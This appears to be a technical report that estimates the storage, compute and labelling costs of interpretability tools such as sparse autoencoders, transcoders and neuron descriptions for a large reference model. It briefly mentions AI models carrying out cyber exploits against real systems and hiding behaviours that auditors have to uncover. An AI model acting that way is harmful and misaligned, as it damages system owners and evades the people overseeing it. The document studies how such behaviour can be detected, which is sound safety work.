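At 2 bytes per number, one activation vector of the reference model takes 32 kilobytes. Saving one vector from every layer takes 3.2 megabytes per token, so 10 billion tokens take 32 petabytes.

The total depends heavily on what the team saves. Lieberum and colleagues saved vectors from three places in each layer (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream) at 4 bytes per number. Doing the same would take six times as much space. A cross-layer transcoder needs both the input and the output of every MLP. Saving both for the 16 billion training tokens in the reference case would take about 100 petabytes, nearly as much as Google DeepMind stored for all of Gemma Scope 2.

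Draye and colleagues reduced activations to 1 byte per number and then compressed the files, which cut storage by a factor of up to 3.6. The process also introduced a 12.5% error into the activations, so the transcoder learns from less accurate data.

Repeating a smaller set of activations can save more. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how many different activations it included. For a dictionary of 16,000 features on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, 20 million activations repeated 64 times worked almost as well as 1.28 billion different ones. Storage fell from 9.5 tebibytes to 153 gibibytes. Across their main experiments, they recommended buffers 8 to 64 times smaller than the full data.

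The number of different activations needed grew roughly in line with the dictionary, at about 1,200 per feature in the longest runs. If this ratio held for much larger dictionaries, the reference case would look like this:

- A dictionary of 16 million features would need about 20 billion different activations, half of the 40 billion in its training run.
- A dictionary of 100 million features would need about 120 billion, so repetition would save nothing in a run of 10 billion tokens.
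- The cross-layer transcoder, with 300,000 features per layer, would need about 370 million tokens. Storage would fall from 100 petabytes to about 2.3.

These are long extrapolations, since the largest dictionary tested had 128,000 features and none was a cross-layer transcoder. A dictionary also cannot learn a concept that is missing from the stored text, however often that text is repeated. If tokens were independent, a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would have a 14% chance of being absent from a sample of 20 million. Koriagin and colleagues chose their sample sizes by average reconstruction quality, which would barely change if a few such concepts were missing. A team looking for rare misbehaviour probably needs a larger sample.

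### Storing or recomputing

A team can avoid most of the storage by running the model again whenever it needs activations. Lieberum and colleagues rejected this option for Gemma Scope. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, and they expected this to hold in general.

Rental prices do not support such a general rule. Running Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes about 80 H100 hours at half of peak speed and costs about $240. Storing the activations from one place in one layer takes about 100 tebibytes, which costs over $700 for 10 days at $20 per terabyte per month. Google's result therefore seems to depend on cheap disks, inefficient forward passes, or both.

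Forward passes are often inefficient in practice. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, for 3 billion tokens. The job took six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each, or 480 GPU-hours. The model has 32 billion active parameters, so if the GPUs were H100s, they ran at about 11% of peak speed. Regenerating the data on H100s would cost about $1,400, while storing the 33 terabytes of compressed activations would cost $660 a month. Storage is therefore cheaper if the team expects to need the data again within two months.

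For 10 billion tokens from the reference model, the comparison depends mostly on the number of layers:

| | One layer | All 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Disk space | 320 terabytes | 32 petabytes |
| Storage for one month | $6,400 | $640,000 |
| One forward pass at 50% efficiency | $9,800 | $9,800 |
| One forward pass at 11% efficiency | $45,000 | $45,000 |

A team that studies one layer should normally store its activations. Storing all 100 layers for a month costs the same as 14 to 65 forward passes, so recomputing is cheaper unless the team reuses the activations very often.

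A team that recomputes activations can still shuffle them. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in groups of about a million and suspected, but did not check, that a perfect shuffle would have made little difference. A group of that size takes up 3.2 terabytes in the reference case, and the team can delete it after use. The main drawback of recomputing is that every change of settings requires another forward pass. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to retrain autoencoders at will, but they acknowledge that recomputing is better when a team knows all its settings in advance or lacks fast disks.

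### Moving data between machines

Stored activations are useful only if the team can read them fast enough. A sparse autoencoder has so few layers that it processes each batch almost immediately, so the next batch must arrive quickly. Training one on Gemma 2 9B required reading more than 1 gibibyte per second from disk. Lieberum and colleagues therefore set up servers that read each batch once and passed it to several training jobs. Training the cross-layer transcoder in the reference case would require about 26 gigabytes per second for six weeks.

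Activations also have to be written quickly. A machine with eight H100s running at half of peak speed can process about 6,700 tokens per second with the reference model. This produces 0.2 gigabytes of activations per second for one layer, or 21 for all layers. The forward pass slows down badly if the model has to wait for the activations to leave the GPU. Goodfire avoided this by copying them to a spare area of GPU memory. A separate process moved them to CPU memory while the model kept running, and another then compressed them and wrote them to disk.

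The heaviest traffic in training a cross-layer transcoder is between the GPUs. Each GPU holds some of the features and uses them to compute part of the predicted MLP output. The GPUs then add up their partial predictions and share the total, so that each can adjust its own weights. In the reference case, a prediction takes 32 kilobytes per token for an ordinary transcoder, which covers one layer, and 3.2 megabytes for a cross-layer transcoder, which covers all 100. Each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic in both cases, because its memory holds the same number of weights, but it exchanges 100 times as much data when training the cross-layer transcoder.

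When GPUs add up their results in the usual way, each one sends about twice the size of the prediction, or 6.4 megabytes per token. A GPU with 20 billion of the transcoder's parameters takes about 0.24 milliseconds per token, so it must send about 27 gigabytes per second. H100 clusters commonly have links of about 50 gigabytes per second for each GPU, which is enough. But if sparse kernels made the arithmetic three times as fast, each GPU would need to send about 80 gigabytes per second, and the network would limit the speed of training.

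Dividing the work differently would remove most of this traffic. If each GPU computes a slice of the final output instead of a partial sum, the GPUs only need to send one another the list of active features and their strengths. With a few hundred active features, that takes a few kilobytes per token instead of several megabytes.

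## How the bill grows with model size and completeness

The estimates so far took the number of features as given. A team that wants to find everything a model represents has to decide how many features that takes, and the answer can change the compute bill by a factor of thousands. Nobody knows the number for any large model, and the available evidence is how often concepts occur in text and how slowly reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow.

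### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released that year. To test how complete the dictionaries were, they gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features that responded most strongly to the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether the explanation was specifically about the concept the phrase named.

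Even the largest dictionary had obvious gaps. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often the concept occurred in the training text. The researchers checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each type. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so it tended to lack features for concepts that occurred much less often than once in 12 million tokens.

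If the pattern continues, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens takes about a billion live features. Such a concept would appear about 54,000 times in the reference model's 54 trillion training tokens, so the model may still have learned it.

Larger dictionaries also need more training text. If each concept has to appear a fixed number of times for a dictionary to learn it, the number of training tokens rises in proportion to the number of features. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet. They expected finding them all, on every layer, to take much more compute than training the model, and considered this untenable without far more efficient algorithms.

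The argument has some gaps, because a dictionary can still describe a concept that has no feature of its own if several broader features together identify it. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are enough to specify New York City.

It is also unclear whether a dictionary's ability to find a concept depends on the concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text or in the model's. The dictionaries were trained on text very similar to Sonnet's own training data, so the experiment could not separate the two effects. If the frequency in the dictionary's text matters, a team could collect 100 million tokens in which a one-in-a-billion concept occurs once per million tokens. A dictionary with a million live features should then find the concept, and training one on a single layer of the reference model would take about 44 H100 hours, or $130. But the team would have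 to know which concept it was looking for, and in that case a probe might work just as well.

### The reference case with 100 million and a billion features

For the reference case, we assume that a dictionary needs to see its rarest concept 100 times. A dictionary of 100 million features then needs 10 billion tokens, and a dictionary of a billion features needs 100 billion. The single-layer formula gives the following shares of the model's training compute:

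| Features per layer | Training tokens | Rarest concept found | One layer | All 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 billion | once in 100 million tokens | 0.2% | 19% |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | once in a billion tokens | 19% | 19 times |

At 50% efficiency and November 2026 prices, the cheapest of these jobs costs about $320,000 and the most expensive about $3.1 billion, compared with $164 million for training the model.

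The cost rises a hundredfold from the first row to the second because the number of features counts twice. Ten times as many features means ten times as many operations on each token, and the team also has to train on ten times as many tokens. For a layer of width d and a dictionary of M features that sees its rarest concept s times, the cost is about

12 × d × s × M² operations.

This leaves out the model's forward pass, which adds only 3% for 100 million features on one layer and much less in the other cases. With s at 100, dictionaries on all 100 layers take as much compute as training the model when each dictionary has about 230 million features.

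Because compute grows with the square of the number of features, better algorithms can help only so much. If sparse kernels reached their theoretical sixfold saving, the largest job would still take about three times the model's training compute, and a fixed compute budget would cover only about 2.4 times as many features. For circuit tracing, a cross-layer transcoder with 100 million features per layer would take about five times the model's training compute, compared with 19% for separate dictionaries.

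A complete description may not need a billion features per layer. Dictionaries of that size would have 3.2 quadrillion parameters in total, over 10,000 times as many as the model. Specifying one arbitrary direction in a space of width 16,000 takes 16,000 numbers, so the model's 300 billion parameters can specify only about 19 million unrelated directions. The model could represent many more concepts by combining shared parts, but a good dictionary would not need a separate entry for every combination. This rough argument sets no strict limit, but it suggests that a dictionary of a billion features might consist largely of variations on a smaller set.

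### How many tokens each feature needs

Both scenarios above use 100 training tokens per feature, fewer than researchers have used in practice. Gao and colleagues used 2,500 per feature for their largest GPT-4 autoencoder, and even that was too few to finish its training.

Larger dictionaries may need fewer tokens per feature. In the GPT-4 experiments, the number of tokens an autoencoder needed before it stopped improving grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. On that trend, ten times as many features would need 4.5 times as many tokens, and the cost would rise 45-fold instead of a hundredfold. Gao and colleagues point out that the trend has to break eventually, because training per feature would otherwise shrink towards zero.

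Koriagin and colleagues trained much smaller dictionaries for longer. Their largest, with 128,000 features, explained 71.1% of the variation in the activations after 640 million tokens and 72.0% after 1.28 billion (10,000 per feature). Training repeatedly on the same stored activations saves disk space but does not reduce the amount of training.

These ratios give very different costs for one layer of the reference model:

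| Basis for the number of tokens | Tokens per feature | 100 million features | 1 billion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest concept seen 100 times | 100 | 0.2% | 19% |
| GPT-4 trend, starting from the largest run | 1,300 and 590 | 2.6% | 1.1 times |
| Same ratio as the largest GPT-4 run | 2,500 | 5% | 4.8 times |
| Same ratio as Koriagin and colleagues' largest dictionary | 10,000 | 20% | 19 times |

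Covering all 100 layers multiplies each figure by about 100. The number of tokens per feature can change the bill by up to a factor of 100, as much as the choice between 100 million and a billion features, so a budget that states the number of features but not the number of tokens is incomplete.

The right amount of training data depends on what the buyer wants from the dictionary. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four types of autoencoder on three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million activations. Reconstruction was often close to that of the 500-million run with far less data, but the features needed much more data to settle. For one type of autoencoder with 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million activations closely matched a feature from the 500-million run. With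 50 million activations, 29% did.

Even the 50-million run used about 3,000 tokens per feature, thirty times the ratio in the cheapest scenario. Some mismatch would remain with any amount of data because the random starting weights differ. Still, a team that stops training when the reconstruction error levels off may end up with a list of features that a longer run would largely replace. That would be a serious problem for a team that plans to cite particular features as evidence, though much less so for one that only needs good reconstructions.

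### How slowly the error falls

Reconstruction error gives another way to estimate the cost of completeness. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes on one layer of GPT-4 and fitted a curve to the lowest error they could reach with a given amount of compute:

normalised error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

C is the compute used to train the autoencoder, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. An error of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an error of 1 is the result of always guessing the average activation. More compute reduces only the second term, so the error cannot fall below the first.

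| Share of GPT-4's pretraining compute | Predicted error | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 0.41 | range of the experiments |
| One ten-millionth | 0.31 | range of the experiments |
| One hundred-thousandth | 0.24 | range of the experiments |
| One thousandth | 0.19 | extrapolation |
| All of it | 0.15 | extrapolation |

With an exponent of 0.084, ten times as much compute removes only about 18% of the reducible error, and halving that error takes 2^(1/0.084), or about 3,800, times as much. Spending as much compute on the autoencoder as OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4 would still leave an error of about 0.15. That is some 100,000 times the compute used in most of the experiments, so the 0.15 figure extrapolates the trend and should not be read as a forecast.

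If the same curve held for a layer of the reference model, the 100-million-feature dictionary, which takes 0.2% of training compute, would have an error of about 0.18. The billion-feature dictionary, which takes 19%, would have an error of about 0.15. Using roughly a hundred times as much compute would therefore reduce the error by only about 0.03.

A larger dictionary may bring more benefit than its reconstruction error shows. Gao and colleagues call it "arguably unprincipled" to compare errors across dictionaries of different sizes, because the goal is to find features and a larger dictionary can reach a low error more easily. In the extreme case, an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own entry, which would reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining them. A rare concept also contributes almost nothing to the average error, so a dictionary can gain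 millions of useful features while its error barely changes.

A second fit describes the error of autoencoders that trained until they stopped improving. With n features, of which k are active on each token, it is

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k × ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

With 128 active features, this simplifies to about 2.1 × n^(−0.22) + 0.18. The predicted error is 0.23 for 16 million features, 0.21 for 100 million and 0.20 for a billion. These are also long extrapolations, because the fit relies on autoencoders with only tens of thousands of features.

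The floor of 0.18 is twice the 0.09 in the first fit. Allowing more active features lowers it, but only to 0.16 with 512 active features. Both fits come from the same model, so the difference is a good reason not to treat either number as a physical limit. In both fits, the error falls very slowly and including a floor improves the fit.

### Error floors and differences between layers

Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor. They suggested that activations may contain structure that a dictionary of directions cannot capture, or unstructured noise that is much harder to model.

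Koriagin and colleagues also found a limit when they fitted a curve to 96 training runs on a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B. With 32 active features per token, the curve levels off at 76% of the variation explained, leaving an error of 0.24 regardless of dictionary size or the amount of training data. Their best dictionary explained 72%. Below the limit, increasing dictionary size helped more than it did in the GPT-4 experiments. About four times as many features would halve the part of the error that comes from limited dictionary size.

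Curvature may explain part of the floor. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares 844 of the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which cover all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It treats the activations on each layer as points on a manifold, a surface that may curve and has fewer dimensions than the space around it. A sum of a few feature directions can only describe a flat patch. If the surface bends, the gap between it and the patch grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from the point where they touch.

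Their measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the differences between layers of the 9B model in how quickly error fell as the dictionary grew. Curvature and depth tend to rise together, so they tested whether depth alone could explain the result. Curvature predicted how quickly error fell in blocks of layers left out of the fit better than any curve based on depth did.

The researchers then built 150 artificial manifolds in which they could vary curvature and the number of dimensions separately. More dimensions mainly made the error fall more slowly as the dictionary grew, while curvature mainly raised the error that remained at the largest dictionary size. Autoencoders reconstructed completely flat manifolds almost perfectly.

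The evidence of a floor is weaker for real models. Only six layers had dictionaries of enough different sizes to estimate one. The floors were higher in layers with higher curvature, but Zaher and colleagues leave open whether they would persist if the dictionary could grow without limit. Google DeepMind also trained its larger dictionaries on different amounts of data, which makes comparisons between sizes less reliable.

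The differences between layers matter for a budget because the GPT-4 curve describes a single layer, five sixths of the way through the model. In both Gemma models, error fell unusually fast at about that depth and more slowly in the middle and final layers. If GPT-4 is similar, multiplying the cost of that layer by 100 will understate the cost of reaching the same error everywhere. Koriagin and colleagues also found differences between layers in Llama, where dictionaries of equal size explained 71.3% of the variation on an early layer, 68.1% in the middle and 69.7% on a late layer. A team should therefore run small trials at several depths before deciding how to divide features among layers.

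### Whether a model has a fixed number of features

The plan to find every feature assumes that there is a definite number of them. Some of the new features in a larger dictionary are only finer versions of old ones. A single feature for San Francisco in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Other features, such as a group about earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

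*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer with a finer ruler. It tested this on small networks with 64 neurons, trained on a task simple enough to limit how many meaningful features there could be. With a moderate penalty on active features, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a very weak penalty, it kept rising because the autoencoder split single features into spurious parts. A very strong penalty made the autoencoder suppress the features entirely. The count can therefore level off, but only under suitable settings, and nobody knows the right count for a frontier model in advance.

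The width of a layer does not settle the question either. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a width proportional to k² × log m is enough for a layer to hold m features, each readable by a simple linear probe, when at most k are active at once. They also proved that nearly as much width is necessary. For a fixed k, doubling the width therefore roughly squares the number of features the layer can hold.

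This is far too high to be a practical cap, but it does not show that a real layer holds a billion features. With 100 active features, k² is 10,000, which is already close to the reference width of 16,000 before including the logarithm and the unknown constants. The theorem also requires the probes to work for every combination of k features, while a language model only has to handle the combinations that occur in text.

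Manifolds complicate the count further. The days of the week, for example, may lie on a circle instead of each having a separate direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that an autoencoder can capture such a shape with a small group of features that span the whole manifold, or with many features that each cover a small region. The same concept could then take up a handful of entries in one dictionary and thousands in another.

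Tiling could make completeness much more expensive. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model an autoencoder as a fixed number of entries that training divides among the features in the data. If every feature is a single direction, each needs only one entry, and the autoencoder learns them in order of frequency. If a common feature is a manifold, extra tiles keep reducing the error a little, which can improve the training objective more than learning a rare feature would.

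The number of features a dictionary finds depends on two exponents, α and β. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the error on a manifold falls as n^−β when n dictionary entries cover it. The number of features found then grows in proportion to the dictionary's size if β is larger than α, but only as the size to the power (1+β)/(1+α) if β is smaller. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, finding ten times as many features would take a dictionary 23 times as large. In one simulation, a single manifold took up so many entries that a dictionary with 100 million of them found only 3 million features.

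Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real autoencoders behave this way. In their experiments, autoencoders kept adding tiles to a plain circle until they had dozens, but stopped early when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which may be more realistic. The results from Claude 3 Sonnet are mildly reassuring too. Between 1 million and 12 million live features, the rarity of the rarest concept the dictionary could find kept pace with the number of live features. It should have grown more slowly if tiles had taken up a growing share of the dictionary. These results stop well short of 100 million features, so a buyer at that scale should check how many features are near-duplicates before paying for a larger dictionary.

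### Growth with the size of the model

Larger models seem to need larger dictionaries. In the experiments on GPT-4 and smaller models of the same design, larger models needed more features to reach the same error with 32 active features per token. Their errors also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Koriagin and colleagues saw a similar difference between two Qwen3 models. A dictionary of 32,000 features explained 79.6% of the variation in a middle layer of the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 74.3% in a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model.

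Covering every layer of a model with dictionaries takes compute that grows much more slowly than the compute for training the model, provided each layer's dictionary keeps the same number of features and training tokens. Suppose developers increase the model's width and depth together and raise its number of training tokens in proportion to its number of parameters. A model with 1,000 times the training compute is then about 3.2 times as wide and 3.2 times as deep, so the dictionaries need ten times as much compute. As a share of the model's training compute, that is a 100-fold decrease.

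The number of features needed per layer probably does not stay fixed. Cost rises with the square of that number, so a tenfold increase would cancel the whole advantage. Interpretability's share of the budget therefore falls if the number grows more slowly than the cube root of training compute, and rises if it grows faster.

Under one simple assumption, the cost of dictionaries grows faster than training compute. Templeton and colleagues speculate that their frequency result may reflect Zipf's law, by which the thousandth most common concept is about a thousand times rarer than the most common one. If a model learns every concept that appears a certain number of times in its training data, the number of concepts rises in proportion to its training tokens. A model with 1,000 times the compute would have about 32 times as many tokens and concepts. If the number of features on each layer rose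 by the same factor, the dictionaries would cost about 10,000 times as much, ten times the growth in training compute.

That calculation depends on every layer having to represent every concept, which may be false. The published experiments show only that larger models need more features, not how that number compares with the cube root, so it is unknown whether cost grows faster or slower than training compute. A laboratory could find out by training dictionaries on several smaller models from the same family as its frontier model and measuring how many features each needs to find the same set of rare concepts.

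## Labelling the parts, and reading neurons without a dictionary

Training a dictionary produces a numbered list of unnamed features. Feature 41,207 may respond to Korean text or to chemical elements, and someone has to look at examples to find out. At one minute per feature, labelling 100 million features would take a person about 1.7 million hours, or more than 800 working years, so researchers have language models write the labels. The same methods work on neurons, and if neurons are readable enough, a laboratory may not need a dictionary.

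### How a language model labels a feature

OpenAI introduced the standard method in 2023, when its researchers used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. It has three steps:

1. A program runs the model over a large body of text and saves the passages on which the neuron is most active, with its activation on each token.
2. A second language model reads these passages and writes a short description, such as "references to Canadian cities".
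3. A language model that sees only the description guesses how active the neuron is on each token of some other passages. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

The third step, called simulation, takes a lot of compute because it needs a guess for every token. In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a pipeline with tests that take less compute. Two of them, detection and fuzzing, need only one answer per passage. In detection, a model reads the description and several passages and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, the passages have some tokens highlighted, and the model judges whether those are the tokens that activate the feature.

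A detection score depends heavily on the passages used for comparison. If a feature responds only to Colorado but is labelled "US states", the label will look almost perfect when tested on random web text, because few of those passages mention any state. Passages about Utah would reveal the mistake, but finding such near misses for every feature takes extra work.

### The cost of labelling 100 million features

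EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 with earlier methods and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about $200,000, or 13 cents per feature. Its own pipeline reduced the cost to $8,500 with the same model and $1,300 with Meta's Llama 3.1. At the earlier rate, the neurons that OpenAI labelled in 2023 would have cost about $41,000.

Those are 2024 prices. For a current estimate, suppose that Kimi K3 does the labelling on rented H100s and processes 10,000 tokens per feature. Forty excerpts of 32 tokens take up about 1,300 of these, which leaves room for instructions, reasoning and scoring. This takes about 2 × 10^15 operations per feature, which costs a third of a cent at half of peak speed. At 11% of peak, the rate estimated earlier for Goodfire's work on Kimi K2, it costs 1.5 cents. The lower speed is probably more realistic, because generating tokens is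 much less efficient than processing input.

| Method | Cost per feature | 100 million features |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 cents | $13 million |
| EleutherAI's pipeline with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 cents | $570,000 |
| EleutherAI's pipeline with Llama 3.1 | 0.09 cents | $87,000 |
| Kimi K3 at 50% efficiency | 0.33 cents | $330,000 |
| Kimi K3 at 11% efficiency | 1.5 cents | $1.5 million |

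Finding the example passages costs extra. A team has to run both the model and the dictionary's encoder to search 10 billion tokens for passages that activate 100 million features on one layer of the reference model. This takes about 3.8 × 10^22 operations, or $62,000 at 50% efficiency.

Labelling is therefore a substantial expense. Excluding the earlier methods, it costs between 0.25 and 5 times as much as the cheapest training run for a dictionary of this size. With 100 million features on each of 100 layers, the labels would cost between $9 million and $150 million. But labelling becomes cheaper relative to training as dictionaries grow, because its cost rises in proportion to the number of features, while the cost of training rises with the square of that number.

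A team can save most of this money by labelling features only when they turn up in an investigation, but then nobody can search the whole dictionary for, say, every feature related to deception. Checking a sample of the labels costs little by comparison. At a minute each, one person can check 1,000 randomly chosen labels in about 17 hours, which is enough to estimate the share of bad ones to within about three percentage points.

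### Human time needed to read a circuit

Each label describes one feature, so someone still has to work out how the features in a circuit fit together. When Anthropic announced its circuit-tracing work in March 2025, it estimated that understanding one circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. It also reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried.

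If a circuit takes three hours to read and a researcher costs $100 an hour, each attempt costs $300 and each satisfying result about $1,200. At $300 per attempt, reading 13,000 circuits costs $3.9 million, as much as the cross-layer transcoder in the reference case. Longer prompts would probably take more time, though agents may now be able to do some of the reading.

The number of circuits a laboratory needs to read depends on its purpose. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has invested heavily in investigating particular incidents, such as its models' cyber exploits against real systems. A few dozen circuits for each incident would cost thousands of dollars, a small fraction of the dictionary's cost. Explaining a model's behaviour in general would require far more circuits than people could read.

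### Cammarata's case for neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in modern models. Cammarata works at Goodfire and previously started the OpenAI project that labelled GPT-2's neurons.

The essay starts with InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model that provided some of the best-known evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit that seemed to spread a car feature into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination. When Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost zero to between 99 and 100%.

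Cammarata then trained versions of this network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, so a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict that smaller networks pack unrelated concepts together. Many neurons that seem to mix concepts may also have grown from one concept into neighbouring ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

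In most modern language models, a neuron's output is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron adds its vector to the residual stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second. For the language-model estimate, Cammarata treats these two cases, called poles, separately. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. The OpenAI project had found about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to each.

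The 90% figure depends on a judgement about what counts as a single function. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be seen as part of the same function or as separate ones. Cammarata says the figure is only a rough guide.

### The critics

The essay drew a lot of praise and some sharp criticism, which MIT Technology Review reported and Newsroom America summarised in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who had defended the field a year earlier in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier.

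Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. There is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, and much of the gap between Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% probably exists because they are counting different things. Someone can know the main function of nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer.

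Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture. Nanda's team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly useful problems, a shift that Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). For a team with those priorities, more readable neurons matter mainly if they improve a practical tool.

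Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far, that the results were not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. This conceded much of Hilton's objection. Answering Potts's complaint about a hunch required measurements, which Goodfire published three weeks later.

### Goodfire's measurements

Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token. They set out three ways neurons could have proved unreadable: a neuron might have no identifiable role, respond strongly to too many different things, or be impossible to describe precisely enough to predict its behavior.

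For the first possibility, the team tested how many neurons the model needs at once. On each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts to zero. The model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by 2.9%. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the model would typically give the correct token about 6% less probability.

This result means that a researcher studying one token can ignore most neurons with a modest loss of accuracy. A developer still couldn't delete 92.2% of the neurons, because the strongest ones differ from token to token, and a neuron that does nothing in one sentence may be essential in the next. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3%.

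For each neuron, the team then traced which earlier neurons caused its strong activations and which later neurons used its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The researchers gave each description to another model, the judge, and tested it in several ways.

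**Detection.** The judge was 95% accurate at predicting whether a neuron would fire in a passage when the alternative was random text. That is a good result, but the comparison is easy for the reason given in the Colorado example above. The same accuracy would not be enough for a monitor. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, the judge would flag about 50 passages wrongly for every one it flagged correctly.

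**Simulation.** The judge guessed the neuron's activation on each token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. To score the guesses, the researchers removed the neuron and measured how much the model's predictions suffered. They then put the guesses in place of the real activations and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The score of 73% is the amount repaired as a share of the most that could be repaired in the test, not the share of guesses that were right. For example, if removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of this is repairable, a score of 73% means that the guesses repair about 0.0058.

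This test is more demanding than OpenAI's correlation score, because a guess counts only as far as it helps the model. But each score is based on the damage from removing one neuron. If a judge replaced thousands of neurons at once, the errors might add up, or later layers might amplify them.

The judge used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is probably the best evidence that the descriptions reflect what the neurons respond to, since a vague label would rarely be enough to write such text.

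### Anthropic's work on what neurons write

Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, published a study of what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why this matters. It is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the token "John". An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention John.

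They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

They read the outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a model's internal vectors into concepts. It averages, over many positions in text, how small changes at one layer affect the model's later computation. Some positions add a lot of noise to this average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

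A lens is much smaller than a dictionary because it needs only one linear map per layer. If each map turns a vector of width 16,000 into another of the same width, the maps for all 100 layers of the reference model contain about 26 billion numbers. A dictionary of 100 million features on a single layer contains 3.2 trillion.

In a second study, Shone and Dunlap found that adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of its base version helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Fine-tuning largely reused neurons' existing functions, so a company may be able to keep most of its labels when it turns a base model into a chat model.

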